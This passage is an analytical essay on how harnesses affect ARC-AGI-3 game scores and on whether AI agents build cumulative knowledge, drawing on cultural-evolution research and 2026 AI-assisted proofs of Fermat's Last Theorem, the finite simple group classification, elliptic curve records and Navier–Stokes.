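The harness accounts for a large part of the scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The effect was even larger in a result from before the launch, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University on a variant of one game.

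On another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% both with and without that harness. Researchers had developed harnesses using three public games, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that the benefits don't reliably transfer to unseen games. A designer who has studied the games can build useful strategies into a harness, in which case the score partly measures the designer's intelligence.

The provider adapter is different because it supplies no strategies for the games and just preserves what the model has already done and thought. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of help in OpenAI's experiment and scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 100% on the harder semi-private ones. The harnesses may have differed in detail, but better memory alone can't plausibly explain that gap. Scores under the standard harness also rose from 0.5% to 81.2% between March and December.

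Results from ARC Prize's contest are mixed on whether extra machinery helps. According to ARC Prize, one of the three teams that won an early prize got its best score after turning off all of its extra machinery. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), however, attributes a score of 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard to many complementary design and training choices. That system used an open model on a single graphics card and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%, Faisal reports, and the grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

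The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standard harness to OpenAI by saying official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that all models face the same test. This is a good reason when comparing models with each other, but it is less convincing when comparing them with people, because the human testers didn't lose their train of thought after every move.

So the adapter scores are better evidence of whether a current system can work out unfamiliar rules. Finding the rules seems to depend mostly on the model, while keeping track of them depends on both the model and the adapter. A model that works out on move 10 what a key does, but has lost that information by move 60, has built a representation it can't keep without help.

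### Applying the four tests to a rule program

A program that an agent has written for one of these games is easier to assess than a network's activations, because researchers can read it without training a probe. The program clearly represents something absent from the input, since the screens show only particular objects in particular places, not the rule that connects them.

Whether the agent built the representation depends on its training. The semi-private games are new, but a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games invented by other models. There is some evidence that this happened with the earlier ARC tests. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' numerical code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention it. A model trained this way might recognise a game's mechanics and only have to work out how they fit together. That would be less impressive,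 but it would still involve more than recall, since people also rely on familiar mechanics when they learn a game.

The agent in Rodionov's system uses the program to plan before it acts, so its behaviour depends on the program by design. Researchers could confirm this by reversing the direction of a rotation in the code and checking whether the agent's next plan changes to match. GPT-6 Astra may rely on its shorthand notes to choose its moves, or it may write them after choosing. ARC Prize describes the notes but doesn't report altering them to see what the model would do.

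A rule program does best on what-if questions. The agent can try an action on a copy of the current state and discard the result, without losing track of the real game. It can also start from a state it has never visited, but the answer may be wrong there because the verifier can check the program only against what has already happened.

### What small games leave out

The games suit this method unusually well because their rules are deterministic, so a single wrong prediction proves that the program is wrong. If an action worked only 70% of the time, even a correct program would often fail to predict the next screen, and the agent would have to decide whether the mismatch was due to an error in the program or to chance. That would take many more observations, and therefore more actions.

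An agent on a small grid can see most of what matters. It may have to remember what it is carrying or where a patrol is going, but it rarely has to infer much hidden information from scattered clues. By contrast, someone taking over an unfamiliar software project has to decide which of thousands of files matter before they can start writing down its rules.

The games are also short. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, so even a perfect score is weak evidence that an agent could keep a representation accurate for a week. The game does not change while the agent thinks, and many mistakes are easy to undo. Players are not told the goal, but a designer has chosen one, and moving to the next level shows that they have reached it. In open-ended work, an agent may have to decide what counts as success and may never get such a clear signal.

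Each player also has to learn the game alone. Someone stuck on cd82 at home could ask a friend who had finished it, and might learn in one sentence what took the friend fifty moves to discover.

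## Whether AI systems build on what others have learned

A friend who has finished the game cd82 might say, "Whichever way the bucket faces, that side gets the paint." Someone who hears this before playing has to imagine the bucket turning, because they haven't seen it move yet. They also have to decide whether to believe the advice, since the friend may be thinking of another game. If the advice is right and they then find a quicker way through the level, they can pass on both the advice and the quicker route to the next player.

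Researchers call knowledge that grows this way cumulative culture. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared it to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. Someone invents a crude version of a tool or practice, others copy it, someone improves it, the improved version spreads, and the process repeats without slipping back. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reduce the idea to four criteria:

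1. Someone's behaviour changes, or a product of it does.
2. Others learn the change socially.
3. What they learn improves their performance.
4. These steps repeat, so that performance keeps improving.

Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, but no meerkat improves on the habit, so this learning fails the last criterion. Fashions in first names spread without making anything work better, so they fail the third.

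Homing pigeons meet all four criteria. In an experiment by Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro, one bird learned a route home over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with a bird that didn't know it. The researchers then replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, and repeated this over five generations. By the end, these chains of birds flew shorter routes than lone birds or unchanged pairs that kept flying the same route. Without those controls, practice alone could have explained the improvement.

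Human culture also has features that nobody has demonstrated in other species. Later knowledge depends on earlier knowledge, as calculus does on arithmetic. Traditions branch and recombine. People find new uses for inventions, which can also create new problems to solve. Mesoudi and Thornton suspect that these extra features explain human success better than the four core criteria do.

### What a learner has to represent

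A young pigeon can learn a route by flying it beside an older pigeon, with the landmarks in view, so cumulative culture in the minimal sense doesn't require anyone to understand a description, though language does. *Language and the Evolution of Cognition* (Gärdenfors, 1995) argues that a symbol, unlike a signal, refers to a detached representation, so a listener needs that representation to understand the symbol. The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* similarly argues that teachers can only hint at an idea until the child constructs it.

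The learner also has to get it right, because errors in copying can stop the ratchet. Joseph Henrich showed how in a 2004 model that Mesoudi and Thornton call the most influential in the field. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but results vary by an amount β, and occasionally a lucky learner does better than the original. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

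−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

If α is seven times β, skill grows only in populations of more than about 616 learners. Smaller populations gradually lose what they knew.

AI agents can copy a file perfectly, so α would be zero if copying the file were enough to pass on what it contains. But an agent can misread a correct file or accurately pass on a false one, and the mistake then carries over into later work.

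### The view that models only pass knowledge on

A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though the price itself knows nothing. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, place large models in the same family as prices, libraries and print. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Culture grows because individuals can act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models in the light of evidence and set themselves new goals.
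2. Large models lack these abilities. They sample text and images, and have no conception of truth and falsity.
3. Large models are therefore a technology for transmitting and reorganising what people have learned, and not agents that could add to it themselves.

Farrell and colleagues nevertheless think large models could be as important as print and might reveal connections no person has noticed. They also accept that a future artificial system could have the abilities that current models lack. *AI as Social Technology* restated the view in 2026, calling it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

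The premise about what models lack is an empirical claim, and the evidence on it has changed a good deal since March 2025. Four mathematical projects from 2026 are useful tests because mathematics makes it unusually easy to see what the agents received, what they added and whether it was correct.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to rewrite a proof of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, and says that people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the goal.

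The agents built heavily on earlier work. They followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's published account of Wiles's argument, relied on Mathlib (the standard library of Lean proofs), and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects.

Several earlier attempts had failed. Anthropic says the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, adds that they duplicated each other's work. The successful run used the lab's platform, also called Prove2Me, which keeps a shared graph of statements. Each statement has a description in ordinary language, links to the statements it depends on and, eventually, a proof. An agent could look up what the others had proved, pick an open statement and use an earlier result without reading its proof.

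The graph seems to have given the agents an accurate record of the project that they couldn't maintain by themselves. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the successful run also had a new harness, and about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts.

Earlier work made later work easier. On day 10, an agent took over a step that another agent had expected to take weeks and finished it in 2 hours and 16 minutes. It explained that a proof it had written earlier in the run already contained most of the hard part.

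The agents also usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Lean can't do this, because it rejects a faulty proof without establishing that the statement is false. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma. Another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about, before anyone had written a proof that used the lemma.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems have no conception of truth and falsity, at least if having one means being able to test a claim and withdraw it. Farrell and colleagues could answer that the reliability came from Lean and several reviewers. That is partly true, but human mathematicians also depend on referees. A better reason for caution is that Claude itself chose most of the published excerpts of its reasoning, and Anthropic has not independently checked the mathematics in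 them.

The project is weaker evidence of innovation. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a human effort to do the same thing, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. But he told Anthropic that such machine-written proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon", as a ratchet requires.

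### An error in the longest proof

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents to translate a proof of the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, which took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines. A group can be, for example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes, and the classification lists all the finite simple groups. Its original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

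As with Fermat, the agents started from other people's work. Axiom gave them an initial blueprint of the proof, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 715 papers and books for the finished project in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The translation exposed mostly minor problems, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but 34 were noteworthy.

The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that nothing is missing from the list. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true, but its 1986 proof depended on a false assertion. In the Chinese report *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), 虎嗅网 gives the counterexample, a group called PSL₂(49), and says that the repair needed a new theorem, "preservation of simple tops", which uses a theory that Ronald Solomon developed in 1976.

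This case is harder to reconcile with the cultural-technology view than the Fermat proof is. The project started from an accepted result, found that the argument for it failed, and left a corrected version for others to use. A system that only reproduced the literature would have repeated that the theorem was proved in 1986. It is less clear how much of this to credit to the agents. 虎嗅网 presents the AI as the discoverer, but also reports that Solomon and another expert, Richard Lyons, collaborated on the new theorem. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed the work throughout.

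### Elliptic curves and a technique from 2006

An elliptic curve is the graph of an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians look for points on it whose coordinates are both fractions, and they can construct more by drawing lines through the ones they have. The curve's rank is the number of independent starting points that generate infinite families this way, and nobody knows whether ranks have a limit.

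| Rank of at least | Year | Found by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 | 2006 | Noam Elkies |
| 29 | 2024 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| 30 and 31 | 2026 | Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, with Claude |
| 32 | 2026 | Klagsbrun, Elkies and Samuel Li, and separately a group in Sydney |

Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and Howell used a fairly simple prompt and a Claude model that isn't public. The two already knew the field well. The evidence is easy to share. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's entry for the rank-30 curve, *curve #273*, lists 30 independent points that others can check.

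All the new record curves come from Elkies's method of slicing a particular surface in the right way. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Li estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves and found three of rank 32. For decades Elkies's surface was the only useful one, but Li has also discovered several others that work about as well. When curves of ranks 30 and 31 appeared within days of each other, Lewis Combes, one of the Sydney group, half expected an unpublished method to produce a new record every week. That did not happen, and he sees no hint that anyone has such a method.

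*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* distinguishes getting better at exploiting phenomena people already use from learning to exploit new ones. It attributes the unparalleled diversity and complexity of human culture to the second process. The curve records resemble the first process. They meet the four core criteria, since people and AI systems took up a technique and improved the results in several steps. They also fit the cultural-technology view better than the other cases do, because a person had the idea that made them possible.

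### Who had the idea for Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow that follows them can break down. OpenAI published a solution in September 2026. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

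The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had entered into its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with a lot of help from AI, in which the breakdown happens without any outside force. Terence Tao describes the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

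In terms of the four criteria, the two sides disagree about whether social transmission took place. If OpenAI is right, the result is strong evidence that a system of agents can innovate. If Buckmaster is right, the agents turned somebody else's idea into a complete proof in under four days. That would still be more than transmission, since nobody had published a proof, but we would learn less from it about where new ideas come from. The public statements don't settle which account is correct.

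### Experiments with a control

Unlike Sasaki and Biro's pigeon study, none of these projects compared its agents with others that did the same amount of work without sharing. Schmidgall and Moor (2025) came closer in *AgentRxiv*, which gave AI agents a shared server for research papers. The agents looked for better ways to prompt a small language model on a set of 500 maths problems, wrote up what they found and read earlier papers before trying again. The small model's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2%. When the agents couldn't read earlier papers, accuracy levelled off at about 74%. It reached 79.8% when three groups of agents worked in parallel and shared their papers.

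Access to earlier work accounted for about half of the improvement. This is reasonable evidence of accumulation, although the task, like the pigeons' route home, is narrow and has an upper limit on performance.

*Language and Experience* (2025) tested whether knowledge survives when one learner teaches the next. In each of ten video games, a learner played, taught the next learner and was replaced, for ten generations. Scores rose in every game except two that the learners had mastered from the start. In two others, later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. One of these had many interdependent rules, and a learner who knew them all could still lose with one wrong push. Knowledge that was easy to put into words accumulated more reliably. Each new learner also had only one teacher, so no other teacher could correct a poor lesson.

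These scores improve on those of earlier generations. To show that the chain itself helped, researchers would have to compare it with a single learner that played for as long as the whole chain.

More open-ended accumulation seems to depend heavily on the conditions. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents in a simulated world could leave artifacts for others. They extended earlier artifacts and formed institutions when environmental pressure, limits on their own cognition and shared artifacts reinforced one another. Otherwise, their societies collapsed or stopped building on what they had. The study concludes that scale, intelligence and creativity are not enough by themselves. But an agent can extend an artifact without making it more useful, so a long series of extensions doesn't by itself meet the criterion of improved performance.

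*AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a system built by a team centred on Tsinghua University. It proved four theorems in Lean that are needed for the classification of finite simple groups, each using the ones before. The system keeps a map of the proof that records failed routes as well as successful ones, so that agents don't repeat the failures. When something is doubtful, it stops and passes the question to a person. It worked 4.2 times faster with parallel work than without, which shows the benefit of dividing the labour but doesn't isolate the benefit of recording failures.

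### Learning that lasts outside the model

The Claude agents that finished the Fermat proof on day 11 had the same weights as on day 1, so producing 29,511 theorems had not made the model any better at mathematics. The agents kept what they learned only in their notes and the shared graph, and it would change a model's weights only if a developer later trained the model on it. One could therefore say that the library accumulated knowledge, while the model only read from it and wrote to it.

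Much the same is true of people, since a good deal of human mathematics would not count as knowledge if it had to be in someone's head. According to 虎嗅网, no one had ever read the whole proof of the classification from beginning to end. The proof was spread across hundreds of articles, and an error in one of them went unrepaired for 40 years. The Gradient also points out that external storage lets learners share knowledge without a chain of personal contact.

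The comparison fails when it comes to reading the library. A student who works through a proof gets better at the next one and picks up habits and hunches that the proof doesn't mention, while a model benefits only as long as the text is in its context window. At ten tokens a line, the Fermat proof would be about 130 million tokens, far more than a one-million-token window can hold. The agents managed because they could safely use a checked theorem without reading its proof. Few other fields allow this; a doctor who takes over a colleague's patient, for example, usually needs the reasons for the diagnosis as well as the diagnosis.

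AI systems have an advantage over people in acquiring recorded knowledge, because a developer can train a model on the contents of a library once and copy the result as often as it likes. Mesoudi and Thornton note that human learning may take more effort as culture accumulates, because every child has to master arithmetic before calculus, and this could slow further progress. The Fermat proof is public, so future models may well learn from it. But the agents that made the discoveries don't decide what goes into the next training run, which can't include lessons they never wrote down.

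A library also preserves mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Xena warns that AI-written Lean code needs its own tests before anyone relies on it. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that its agents had proved the right statement of Fermat's theorem.

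Most research has no equivalent of Lean, which checks proofs automatically. People at Epoch AI caught GPT-6 Astra's false finding about other models' missing answers. If the finding had gone into a library that only other agents read, those agents would have built on it unless they noticed the error themselves.
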